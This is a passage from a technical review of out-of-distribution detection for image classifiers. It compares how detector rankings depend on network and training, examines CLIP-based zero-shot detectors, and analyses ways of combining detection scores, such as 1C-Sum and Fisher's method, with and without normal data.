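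Detectors can also make a different mistake, flagging familiar things because they look unusual. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared detectors on new classes in ordinary photographs and on known classes in altered styles. The new classes came from a hand-checked collection, also called ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 pictures from 637 classes according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The altered styles came from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes.

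Energy, ViM and ReAct were clearly better at detecting the renderings than the new classes, even when the two groups were about equally similar to ImageNet in appearance. This tendency seemed weaker for MP. In one example, the three detectors rated a normal picture as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After a modest change in the picture's appearance, the figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct, although the network still predicted the same class.

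In 2021, only the scores based on stored statistics reacted to appearance and missed new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* reports a milder form of the problem in the energy score, which uses only the logits. For a wildlife camera, this could mean more alarms for deer in fog than for an unknown marsupial in good light.

### Same architecture, different ranking

Bitterwolf and colleagues' results on NINCO show that network type alone doesn't determine how well energy works, although the table of 18 detectors suggests that it works on convolutional networks and does poorly on transformers. DeiT3-B is a vision transformer with the same basic design as ViT-B but a different training recipe. "Pretrained" here means trained first on ImageNet-21K.

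| Network | MP, AUROC | ML, AUROC | Energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained | 87.2 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| ViT-B | 81.4 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| DeiT3-B | 81.7 | 76.4 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 87.9 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.1 | 76.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.2 |

Energy is 5.5 points better than MP on one vision transformer and 15 points worse on another. Across all 26 networks, MP's AUROC ranges from 77.9% to 87.9% and energy's from 64.5% to 92.7%. Energy beats MP on only five networks by AUROC but on eleven by FPR95, so the comparison also depends on the measure.

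*One Model, Many Behaviors* measured this dependence in 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and network explained another 21%, more than either the detector or the network alone. Several detectors, including ASH and GradNorm, did best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe, which their developers had probably used for testing. Recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two pictures, narrowed the range of maximum logits and made those of normal and OOD pictures overlap more. The study tuned settings on both ID and OOD samples, so an operator with borrowed settings might see even more variation.

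*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* comes closest to showing how to tell in advance which detector suits a given network. It ranked 22 detection scores on small convolutional networks trained with three methods and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using CIFAR-scale images and Tiny ImageNet as the normal data. On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit were repeatedly among the best scores for near shifts. Scores based on the geometry of the features did better for far shifts, but the leading ones need training data. On the transformers, most of the best scores for far shifts measure the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the normal data, which also requires training data.

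The study links the rankings to neural collapse, a pattern in which each class's features cluster tightly around their average and the classifier's weight vectors line up with those averages. A simple model trained on eight measurements of collapse in one type of convolutional network picked a shortlist of scores for another type. The shortlist's shortfall from the ideal choice was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the best fixed score. But on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the model's shortlists did about as well as random ones of the same size.

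Most of the eight measurements need the training data, but those that describe the angles and lengths of the weight vectors need only the matrix $W$. One of these, how evenly the weight vectors spread out, correlated with the rankings more strongly than any other single measurement in three of the four training settings (two of the three convolutional settings and the transformers). A predictor using only $W$ would be worth trying, though the study doesn't test one.

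### Detectors built from class names

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from captioned pictures to turn images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when the image and text match. To build a zero-shot detector, an operator puts each class name into a phrase like "a photo of a deer" and uses the cosine between the picture's vector and each phrase's vector as the logit for that class.

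This needs no training pictures, so in principle she could run such a detector beside her own classifier using only its list of labels. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven of these detectors with 17 normal datasets. The table gives the FPR95, here the percentage of OOD pictures that pass, for three scores that use only class names. MCM is the maximum softmax probability of the cosines.

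| Normal data | ML | Energy | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75 | 97 | 61 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61 | 22 | 98 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 40 | 16 | 97 |
| Clipart | 97 | 100 | 85 |

De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to two kinds of evidence, which they call level (the highest cosine) and sharpness (the highest cosine minus the average). Suppose one picture has cosines of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 with three class names, and another has 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10. The second matches every class name less well, but both have a sharpness of 0.06, and MCM, like any softmax score, gives both the same score. For bird species, level separates normal from OOD pictures almost perfectly, but MCM discards it. On ImageNet, which has a thousand class names, sharpness is more useful.

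Unlike in an ordinary classifier, energy here does not follow the top logit, because the cosines vary so little that their log-sum-exp is almost a constant plus their mean.

Each of the seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. Changing the vision-language model changed which of five class-name scores performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons. Some of the worst figures come from a harsh test, because most of the datasets shared a single pool of OOD photographs, which could contain familiar categories. When the normal data was clip art, photographs of almost anything probably matched the phrase "a photo of a" better than the normal pictures did. Still, an operator would not have learned any of this from a benchmark average.

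### Larger pretrained networks

Some evidence suggests that the choice of detector matters less as networks grow. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two very different detectors on features from large pretrained networks. One measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the overall average of the features. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether the local shape of their distribution around an input is typical. Both need unlabelled normal data, so neither can be used in the data-free setting.

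With 200 ImageNet classes as normal data and SSB-hard and NINCO as OOD data, Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 70.7% on the smallest DINOv3 network and ReSCOPED had 61.4%. On the middle size they had 79.7% and 83.4%, and on the largest 88.7% and 88.2%. Both detectors improved with size, and the gap between them shrank from 9.3 points on the smallest network to 0.5 on the largest. Language models showed a similar pattern. With film reviews as the normal text, Mahalanobis led by 17.5 points on the smallest of three Qwen3 models and by 0.2 on the largest.

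This is encouraging for operators who have normal data and can choose a large network. It is weaker evidence about detectors in general, because two methods that use the same features might converge while a logit score or ASH does not. EVA02-L's 65.0% FPR95 on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also suggests that a large network can leave hard shifts largely undetected, whichever detector an operator picks.

### What remains of the 2021 pattern

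Detectors have remained weak on hard shifts through every change of network and detector described here, even if contaminated test sets exaggerate the weakness. Some scores can also still rank inputs backwards, and these now include GradNorm on transformers. Which scores fail on which easy shifts depends on the network. Architecture explains the collapse of ASH and GradNorm fairly well, but the results for energy depend at least as much on training.

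Whether DMS and DSS still detect noise as well as they did in 2021 remains largely untested, because Shin and Kim, Bitterwolf and colleagues, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* all leave these scores out. Transformers that use only layer normalisation don't store the statistics needed to compute them. On this evidence, GEN or MP is the safest single choice for an operator with such a network and no data, and ASH and GradNorm are the ones to avoid.

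## Combining scores without training data

Relying on a single score, even a steady one such as GEN or MP, leaves an operator exposed to whatever that score misses. Most of the scores cost almost nothing to compute, so she could calculate several for each input and combine them. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. She doesn't know which shift is coming.
2. No single score covers every shift.
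3. The scores fail on different inputs.
4. The combination keeps enough of each score's signal.

The first premise usually holds, but not always. For example, a park service that knows its cameras sometimes lose colour could use IN-DMS-AOS, the version of DMS-AOS based only on the input. This score got between 92% and 99.7% on grey pictures of digits and clothing in all of the 2021 tests, and combining it with a dozen other scores would probably make detection worse.

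The evidence that no score covers every shift is a little weaker than it looks. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) compared 17 detectors, many of which need training data, and found that at least nine of them reached the top three for some pairing of network and test set. So no detector is always best, but the finding doesn't rule out a score that is rarely best and never terrible, which might be enough for an operator.

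Scores fail on different inputs, as DMS and T1000 did, but a failing score's effect on a combination depends on how it fails. A score with an AUROC of 50% adds random variation to the total, while one with an AUROC of 5% cancels evidence from the other scores.

### Does the signal survive?

A score that doesn't respond to a shift can still weaken a sum of scores, because it adds noise that obscures the signal from the others. Suppose one score rises by four standard deviations on some shift, which gives it an AUROC of 99.8%. If an operator adds 13 independent scores that don't respond to the shift, all on the same scale, the AUROC of the sum is only about 78%. Real scores aren't independent, so the actual drop may differ.

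Rakotoarivony offers a proof that seems to remove this worry. His scores are higher for normal inputs, and he measures separation by the difference in means,

$$V(S)=\mathbb E_{\text{normal}}[S]-\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}[S].$$

His proposition is that the product of several scores separates at least as well as the best of them:

$$V(S_1\cdots S_n)\ \ge\ \max_i V(S_i).$$

The proof assumes that every score shifts in the expected direction on OOD inputs, on average, and that the scores vary together at least as much on normal inputs as on OOD inputs. It also rescales the scores so that their OOD means are at least 1. The reversed batch-normalisation scores violate the first assumption, which an operator without samples can't check.

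A more basic problem is that a larger difference in means does not guarantee a better ranking. Let $S_1$ be 3 for every normal input and 2 for every OOD input, which separates them perfectly. Let $S_2$ be 1 or 19 with equal probability, regardless of the input. All the assumptions hold. The product is 3 or 57 for normal inputs and 2 or 38 for OOD inputs, so the difference in means grows from 1 to 10, consistent with the proposition. But the AUROC falls from 100% to 75%, because a normal input that scores 3 now ranks below an OOD input that scores 38.

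His experiments are better evidence for combining than the proof. With ImageNet as the normal data and a convolutional network called BiT, his combination let 27.6% of OOD pictures pass at the usual 95% acceptance rate, compared with 33.2% for the best single method. On a vision transformer tested with the Places scenes, however, it did slightly worse than plain energy, letting 46.7% pass compared with 45.3%. The method also needs normal data, because one of its components uses the average features of each class.

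### Any, majority, maximum or sum

The simplest rule is to flag an input if any detector fires. The trouble is that false alarms accumulate. If three independent detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one fires on a normal input is

$$1-0.95^3=14.3\%.$$

If 14 independent detectors each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of detectors, so with three detectors each gets 1.67%. This keeps the combined false alarm rate at or below 5% however the detectors are related. If they are near copies, the correction is stricter than necessary and makes the combination miss more shifts.

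If the scores are on a common scale, applying one threshold to the maximum score flags an input when any detector fires. A majority vote flags an input if more than half of the detectors fire. Summing the scores before applying a threshold means several weak signals can add up to a strong one.

The table gives the share of shifted inputs that each rule flags, to show which shifts it misses. The example uses three independent scores, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs. Every rule has a total false-alarm rate of about 5%.

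| Effect of the shift | Any (or maximum) | Majority | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores rise by 1.5 | 60% | 73% | 83% |
| One rises by 4, the others don't change | 97% | 25% | 75% |
| One rises by 3, the others fall by 1.5 | 81% | 1% | 5% |

Summing the scores works best when many detectors each show weak evidence of a shift, but it is useless when scores that move in the wrong direction cancel the correct one. The any-rule, which flags a shift when at least one detector does, is good at catching shifts that only one detector picks up, but it misses more of the shifts that change every score slightly than the sum does. Majority voting looks like a poor choice here because it ignores a shift that only one detector flags.

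An operator without data can't run this comparison on her own network, because setting a detector to a 5% false-alarm rate requires normal inputs. She needs another way to put the scores on a common scale.

### How 1C-Sum works

Begon and Geurts use random noise for this. Their combined score, 1C-Sum (short for "1-class sum"), takes four steps:

1. Orient every score so that higher means more likely OOD.
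2. Generate pictures of uniform random noise at the network's input size, normalise them like any other input, and run them through the network. Record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each score $h_i$.
3. For a new input, subtract $\mu_i$ from each score and divide by $\sigma_i$.
4. Add the results.

$$H(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{h_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They include 14 of their 18 scores, 10 from the output and last layer and 4 from batch normalisation. They leave out ODIN because it needs a backward pass. They also leave out the three IN- scores, which did badly on noise, because they expected noise to give unsuitable values for rescaling those scores.

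A rough calculation shows why noise pictures are unsuitable for rescaling IN-DMS. The average brightness of a 32 × 32 noise picture is almost always close to 0.5, so IN-DMS averages about 0.02 on these pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph has an IN-DMS of 0.68. Rescaling that score with the noise mean and standard deviation would add more than 100 to the sum and make an ordinary photograph look extremely suspicious.

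For example, on noise, a confidence score might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a batch-normalisation score might have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Input | Confidence score | Batch-norm score | Rescaled scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal photo | 0.02 | 10 | −4.8 and −7.0 | −11.8 |
| Unknown scene | 0.35 | 9 | −1.5 and −7.1 | −8.6 |
| Corrupted image | 0.05 | 60 | −4.5 and −2.0 | −6.5 |

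Both OOD inputs rank above the normal photo, although each score clearly detects only one of them. The sums are all negative because zero corresponds to noise, and any photograph looks less strange than noise. So zero isn't a sensible threshold, and choosing one is a separate problem.

If the network's response to the photographs stayed the same but the confidence score had a standard deviation of 1.0 on noise instead of 0.1, the normal photo would get −0.48 − 7.0 = −7.48 and the unknown scene would get −0.15 − 7.1 = −7.25. The scene's margin over the normal photo would shrink from 3.2 to 0.23. A second normal photo with a batch-norm score of 13 would get −7.18 and rank as more suspicious than the scene.

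This follows from the formula. The terms $\mu_i/\sigma_i$ are the same for every input, so the noise means don't affect the ranking or the AUROC. 1C-Sum ranks inputs by a weighted sum of the raw scores, with weights $1/\sigma_i$, so the noise affects the ranking only through these 14 weights.

The sum has this advantage over the maximum when noise is the only reference. On the three inputs above, the maximum of the rescaled scores is −4.8, −1.5 and −2.0, which separates them well. But some networks are very confident about noise. If the confidence score had a noise mean of 0.1, the maximum would be −0.8 for the normal photo and −0.5 for the corrupted image, and the margin between them would drop from 2.8 to 0.3. The margins in the sum would not change.

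### Results

Begon and Geurts tested 1C-Sum on the same nine pairings of network and normal data as the individual scores. For each pairing, they ranked it against all 18 scores and the supervised classifier, then averaged the ranks over the OOD sets. Its average rank ranged from 4.2 to 6.0 out of 20. It came second to the supervised classifier in five pairings. It came third in three and fourth in one, where ANG, ANG++ or ODIN ranked above it.

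Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so the table compares the AUROCs of 1C-Sum and ANG, the angle score. The averages and minimums are over each pairing's OOD sets.

| Normal data | Network | 1C-Sum, average rank | 1C-Sum, average AUROC | ANG, average AUROC | 1C-Sum, lowest AUROC | ANG, lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
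| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 4.7 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 4.7 | 91.9 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 6.0 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 68.6 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 4.2 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 61.8 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet | 4.4 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 71.7 | 79.7 |
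| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 4.3 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 64.0 | 75.5 |

1C-Sum has the higher average in eight of the nine pairings, by between 1 and 5.5 points. But most of the OOD sets are easy, so the average depends mostly on how well a detector does on easy shifts. ANG has the higher minimum in six pairings, by up to 13 points, and where 1C-Sum's minimum is higher, the difference is at most half a point.

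Scores are usually combined to protect against a bad failure, and ANG alone did this better than 1C-Sum. The comparison is a bit unfair because ANG was chosen after the results were known, and an operator in 2021 might well have picked NORM. Still, it seems wrong to describe 1C-Sum as the cautious choice.

The combination does protect against an overconfident network. Late in training, when T1000 lost 14 points on noise, 1C-Sum fell only from nearly 100% to 97.8%. Its spread between training runs was also smaller, at 2.7 points compared with 9.0.

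1C-Sum is less useful for catching the network's own mistakes. Its AUROCs for distinguishing misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures from correctly classified ones were 85% to 89% across the three networks, while MP's were about 93% on all of them. DMS and DSS were below 50%, so pictures the network gets wrong tend to match the stored statistics slightly better than those it gets right. For flagging both errors and OOD inputs, 1C-Sum had the best average rank of the data-free scores in four of the six CIFAR pairings.

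### The failure on LSUN

Begon and Geurts write that when another score beats 1C-Sum, "it is never by far". This is fair as a description of the average ranks, where the largest gap is between 5.4 for 1C-Sum and 3.4 for ODIN. It is not true of individual shifts. Their supplementary tables give these AUROCs for networks trained on ImageNet, with LSUN scenes as the OOD data:

| Score | ResNet-50 | WideResNet | DenseNet-121 |
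|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| T1000 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| ANG | 74.7 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
| DMS | 38.2 | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| DSS | 31.1 | 27.2 | 30.7 |
| DSS-EXT | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.3 |
| 1C-Sum | 61.8 | 71.7 | 64.0 |

With ResNet-50, 1C-Sum is 18.6 points behind ODIN, and every score from the output and last layer beats it, even NORM. In the supplement, Begon and Geurts acknowledge that 1C-Sum lags on LSUN, and on MNIST when a CIFAR set is the normal data. The MNIST gap reaches 19 points for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where 1C-Sum gets 79.5% and IN-DMS-AOS, which they had to leave out of the sum, gets 98.8%.

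The batch-normalisation scores are almost certainly the cause on LSUN. DSS and DSS-EXT rank LSUN scenes as more normal than ImageNet pictures on all three networks, so they weaken the evidence from the confidence scores. Begon and Geurts suggest dropping the batch-normalisation scores for LSUN once data become available.

Four scores weakened ten by a surprising amount, and a rough calculation suggests that the four had more than their share of the weight. It assumes bell-shaped scores, with strong correlations within each of the two families (0.8 for the confidence scores and 0.5 for the batch-normalisation scores) and none between them. If every score had the same spread on normal pictures, the sum would have an AUROC of about 72% on ResNet-50, but the actual figure is 61.8%.

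Noise could easily produce such lopsided weights. A network responds similarly to different images of random noise, so many scores barely vary between them and $\sigma_i$ is small. In a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the median 1C-Sum of a normal image is −138.5, an average of about ten noise standard deviations below the noise mean for each of the 14 scores. A score that is especially stable on noise gets an especially large weight, whether or not it detects shifts well.

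Suppose the batch-norm score in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.2 on noise instead of 10. The combined score would then be −354.8 for the normal photo and −356.5 for the unknown scene. A one-unit difference in the batch-norm score in the wrong direction, 9 instead of 10, would outweigh the large and correct difference in the confidence score.

### Double counting

Several of the ten confidence scores are near copies of each other, so the sum counts some of the same evidence more than once. If all ten were identical, the four batch-normalisation scores were independent, and each score had a standard deviation of 1, the confidence family's total would have a standard deviation of 10, compared with 2 for the batch-normalisation family.

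Extra weight on confidence helps detect new classes but makes it harder to detect corruptions that are detectable only from the stored statistics. This balance depends on how many variants of each idea Begon and Geurts happened to include, so adding three more versions of the top logit would change it.

*CORE* is designed to avoid double counting. It also standardises its scores and adds them, but it uses only two, computed from perpendicular parts of the feature vector so that they fail more or less independently. It takes the means and standard deviations from normal data, about 13 training pictures per class for ImageNet. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three deliberately different signals, also standardised on normal data. Both methods suggest that it is better to choose a few dissimilar scores than to sum every score available. An operator can do this without any data,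 but she can't copy their scaling, which requires normal data.

### Possible repairs

The only fix that Begon and Geurts tested was dropping the batch-normalisation scores. In the experiment that split CIFAR-10 into two sets of five classes, this raised 1C-Sum from 71.3% to 76.2% when the set containing airplanes was the normal data, and from 84.3% to 87.7% when the set containing dogs was. In his doctoral thesis, *Supervised machine learning under constraints*, Begon (2021) repeated the test with newly trained networks and added an easier split between animals and vehicles.

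| Normal classes | OOD classes | 1C-Sum, all 14 scores | Without batch-norm scores | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane half | Dog half | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Dog half | Airplane half | 83.8 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Animals | Vehicles | 92.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Vehicles | Animals | 92.0 | 91.0 | 91.8 |

On the close split, including the batch-normalisation scores makes the sum worse, and even the reduced sum is slightly worse than the best single score. On the wider split, including them adds a point and narrowly makes 1C-Sum the best data-free score. Begon concludes that an operator who expects a very close shift should choose the components carefully. For a wildlife camera, that favours dropping the batch-normalisation scores if the main worry is a new species, and keeping them if it is a failing sensor. On pure noise, dropping them could lower the result by much more than a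 point, because several of the remaining scores are unreliable there.

Another option is to group the scores by family, average within each family and then add the averages. I know of no test of this proposal in the data-free setting.

Giving the two families equal weight would stop near copies from accumulating influence, but it would probably not have helped on LSUN, because it raises the batch-normalisation family's share of the vote from 4/14 to 1/2. Under the same assumptions as before, it gives an AUROC of about 61% on ResNet-50, no better than 1C-Sum.

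A better reference than noise might improve the weights. Begon asks whether a set closer to the training data would even make it possible to put the IN- scores back into the sum. He and Geurts were similarly concerned that using noise to find the principal components of the scores would bias the detector towards OOD inputs resembling the noise.

The $\sigma_i$ for 1C-Sum could be taken from the artificial pictures that Chen and colleagues reconstruct from the network, but this is untested. The scores would probably vary too little on these pictures, as they do on noise, because the reconstruction pushes each picture towards a confident prediction and towards the stored means and variances, which are what the scores measure. Chen and colleagues' C2IR detector is also a data-free weighted sum, but over layers instead of scores. Weights based on gradients worked better than equal weights, random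 weights or using only the layer before the output.

Ordinary photographs from a public collection may be a better choice, although using them departs from the strict data-free setting. They wouldn't have to resemble the training data closely, because the ranking depends only on how much each score varies. Begon and Geurts report encouraging figures for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. For DMS, DSS, NORM, PROJ, ACT+, ANG and ANG++, the range spanned by the middle half of the values differs by less than 50% between Tiny ImageNet and normal pictures. For MP and entropy, that range is about 100 and 30 times wider on Tiny ImageNet, so this reference would give them far too little weight, and an operator might leave them out or use T1000 instead. It is unclear whether the resulting sum would beat 1C-Sum, but testing this on public networks would take little computation.

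If she can get even a small sample of normal pictures, she can estimate the spreads directly. She can also use methods based on p-values, copulas or mixtures, such as the one in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024). Without a sample, a reasonable choice is to add up a few dissimilar scores and keep the batch-normalisation scores separate, so that they can raise their own alarm but can't cancel one raised by the sum. Keeping them separate is also untested, and it brings back the extra false alarms of the any-rule.

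## What combining gains when some normal data are available

Most published methods for combining detectors use normal pictures to put the scores on a common scale, and most also include detectors, such as Mahalanobis distance, that need training data. These methods still matter to an operator without data, because she may be able to collect some later. After running its cameras for a month, a park service could ask a ranger to set aside a few hundred pictures of animals that the network knows. The published results give a rough idea of how much such a sample would help.

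### Turning scores into p-values

1C-Sum had to take its scales from random noise. With normal pictures, an operator can measure directly how unusual each score is. The p-value of a score is the share of normal inputs that score at least as high:

$$p_i(x)=\Pr\big(h_i(X)\ge h_i(x)\big),\qquad X\ \text{normal}.$$

If 20 of 1,000 normal pictures have an energy at least as high as a new picture's, the new picture's p-value is 0.02. The p-values of any continuous score spread evenly between 0 and 1 on normal inputs, so scores in different units can be compared.

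Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, convert 14 scores in this way and merge them with Fisher's method, which dates from the 1920s:

$$F(x)=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i(x).$$

If the scores are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom on normal inputs. For two such scores, the combined p-value is $P(1-\ln P)$, where $P=p_1p_2$. The table compares this method with Stouffer's, which converts each p-value to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve and adds them.

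| Two p-values | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 and 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 and 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.29 |

In the last row, one score gives a strong warning while the other has moved the wrong way. Stouffer's method lets the second score cancel the first, much as DSS cancelled the confidence scores in 1C-Sum. In Fisher's method, a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to $F$, whereas the p-value of a normal input adds 2 on average, so one score moving the wrong way can do only limited harm.

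Correlated scores cause a different problem. If the second score is an exact copy of the first and both p-values are 0.05, Fisher's method gives 0.017, although the copy adds no evidence. Brown's correction treats $F$ as a stretched chi-squared variable, $c\,\chi^2_{k'}$, with

$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{2\,\mathbb E[F]},\qquad k'=\frac{2\,\mathbb E[F]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(F)},$$

and estimates the mean and variance from normal data. Two independent scores give a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so $c=1$ and $k'=4$, as before. Two copies give a variance of 16, so $c=2$ and $k'=2$, and the combined p-value returns to exactly 0.05. The correction doesn't change the order of the inputs, though, so near copies keep their extra weight in the ranking. Implementers should also check the direction of the final test, because the decision rule printed in *Combine and Conquer* flags inputs with a small $F$,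 which are the normal ones.

### What Fisher's method gained

The main experiment used ImageNet as the normal data and eight OOD sets. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, SSB-hard | ViT-L/16, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, 14 scores | 89.8 | 75.8 | 96.1 |
| Stouffer, 14 scores | 89.6 | 75.5 | 96.0 |
| MaxCos | 88.4 | 69.6 | 94.9 |
| ReAct | 87.4 | 75.0 | 95.9 |
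| RMDS | 83.5 | 78.2 | 96.1 |
| MP | 83.5 | 75.5 | 92.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.6 | 55.3 | 96.8 |

On ResNet-50, Fisher's method beats the best single detector, MaxCos, by 1.4 points. MaxCos appears to be close to the data-free angle score ANG. If it is, a data-free score comes within 1.4 points of a combination that uses a lot of normal data. On the transformer, Fisher's method is 0.7 points behind Mahalanobis.

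The stronger argument for combining is in the last row. Mahalanobis is the best of the 14 detectors on the transformer and the worst on ResNet-50, so an operator who chose it based on the transformer results could lose 20 points. Fisher's method is at or near the top on both. The gap between Fisher and Stouffer is small here, probably because none of the 14 scores ranked any of the eight sets backwards on ResNet-50. The batch-normalisation scores would be a harder test.

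Dadalto and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which did almost as well, at 89.3%. They subtracted each score's mean on the normal sample, divided by its standard deviation there, and averaged the results. This is the 1C-Sum formula applied to different scores, with normal pictures in place of noise. It needs only 28 numbers from the normal sample.

Fisher's method needs a larger sample because it relies on small p-values. With 99 normal pictures, a standard estimate that counts the new picture as part of the sample can't give a p-value below 1/100. A score just above all 99 therefore adds 9.2 to $F$, and so does a score fifty times higher. If the estimate left out the new picture, both p-values would be zero and $F$ would be infinite. Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the estimated distributions can affect the result, but they don't test how small the sample can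 be.

They tried every subset of the 14 scores. The best subset of four (GradNorm, ReAct, MaxCos and RMDS) reached 91.4%, and the best four for SSB-hard reached 79.7% on that dataset. Finding these subsets required labelled OOD images, and the best subset for an easy shift was quite different. Dropping the worst detector didn't necessarily help. The paper applies its conclusion to a "data-free scenario", which can only mean one where the operator has no OOD data.

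Combining also made no difference on one practical task. Dadalto and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on a stream of ImageNet images with gradually worsening corruption and compared the moving average of each score with the network's true accuracy. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the average correlation was 0.96 for both Fisher's method and MP alone.

### Votes, joint distributions and quantiles

Fisher's method treats each score separately before adding them up. Novello and colleagues compare four other strategies, three of which model the scores jointly:

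- The majority vote gives every detector the same false-alarm rate and counts a tie as an alarm.
- The empirical distribution function is the share of normal pictures that score no higher than the new one on every score at once. A large share is suspicious.
- A copula estimates the same share with a formula, which models each score's distribution first and then the dependence between them.
- Centre-outward quantiles match the score vectors of normal pictures to points on nested spheres, so that each picture gets a level from near 0 (low scores throughout) to 1 (the outer edge). A new picture takes the average level of its five nearest normal pictures.

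Both distribution-function methods suit shifts that raise every score, but people usually combine detectors to catch a shift that only one score detects. Suppose a picture scores higher than 99.9% of normal pictures on one score but only 30% on another, independent score. It then beats about 30% of normal pictures on both. A bland picture at the 60th percentile on both scores beats 36%, so these methods rank it as more suspicious. Fisher's method instead multiplies the p-values, which gives 0.001 × 0.70 = 0.0007 for the first picture and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for the second. A smaller product is more suspicious, so Fisher's method ranks the two pictures correctly.

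For sets of more than two scores, the best version of the copula method assumed that the scores were independent and that each followed a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution fitted in the usual way runs from the lowest normal value to the highest, so this version amounts to rescaling each score to between 0 and 1 and multiplying the results.

Novello and colleagues started with 28 scores. They used a quarter of the normal test images to fit each combination, another quarter to choose which scores to combine, and the remaining half for the final test. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for sets chosen by one of their three search methods. This method tries 1,000 random sets of up to four scores and finds which scores appear most often in the best sets.

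| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 90.7 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 93.0 |
| Majority vote | 91.1 | 95.6 | 81.9 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Empirical distribution | 90.2 | 96.1 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 95.1 |
| Copula | 90.7 | 96.7 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 95.1 |
| Centre-outward | 90.9 | 96.5 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 94.5 |

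The four strategies gain an average of 1.8 to 2.2 points over the best single score across the six columns. These gains are so close that the choice of strategy seems to matter much less than the choice of scores. Combining more than four scores did not improve the results further and sometimes made them worse.

Choosing which scores to combine required OOD data. The search used half of each OOD collection and the final test used the other half, so the combinations were selected on the same kinds of shift they were tested on. Novello and colleagues also drew up shortlists using unrelated stand-in images, which is closer to an operator's position, but they still used the real OOD data to pick the final set from each shortlist. With these shortlists, the copula's result on the ImageNet-200 far-OOD test still fell to 92.6%, slightly below the best single score.

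An operator would struggle to guess which detectors make a good set. For ImageNet-200 near, another search selected four detectors, including ODIN with ASH, which had an AUROC of only 58.9% on its own.

Novello and colleagues say the closest method to theirs is a 2023 one by Magesh and colleagues. It converts scores to p-values and applies a multiple-testing procedure that compares the smallest p-value with a strict limit, the next smallest with a looser one, and so on. Suppose the three p-values for an input are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, and the false-alarm rate is set at 5%. None is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0167, so a Bonferroni test doesn't flag the input. The third limit in such a sequence is 0.05, and the third p-value is below it, so the input is flagged. Simes's method uses the same principle. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Dadalto and colleagues, it scored 89.2%, compared with 88.5%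 for the smallest p-value alone.

### BROAD and the Gaussian mixture

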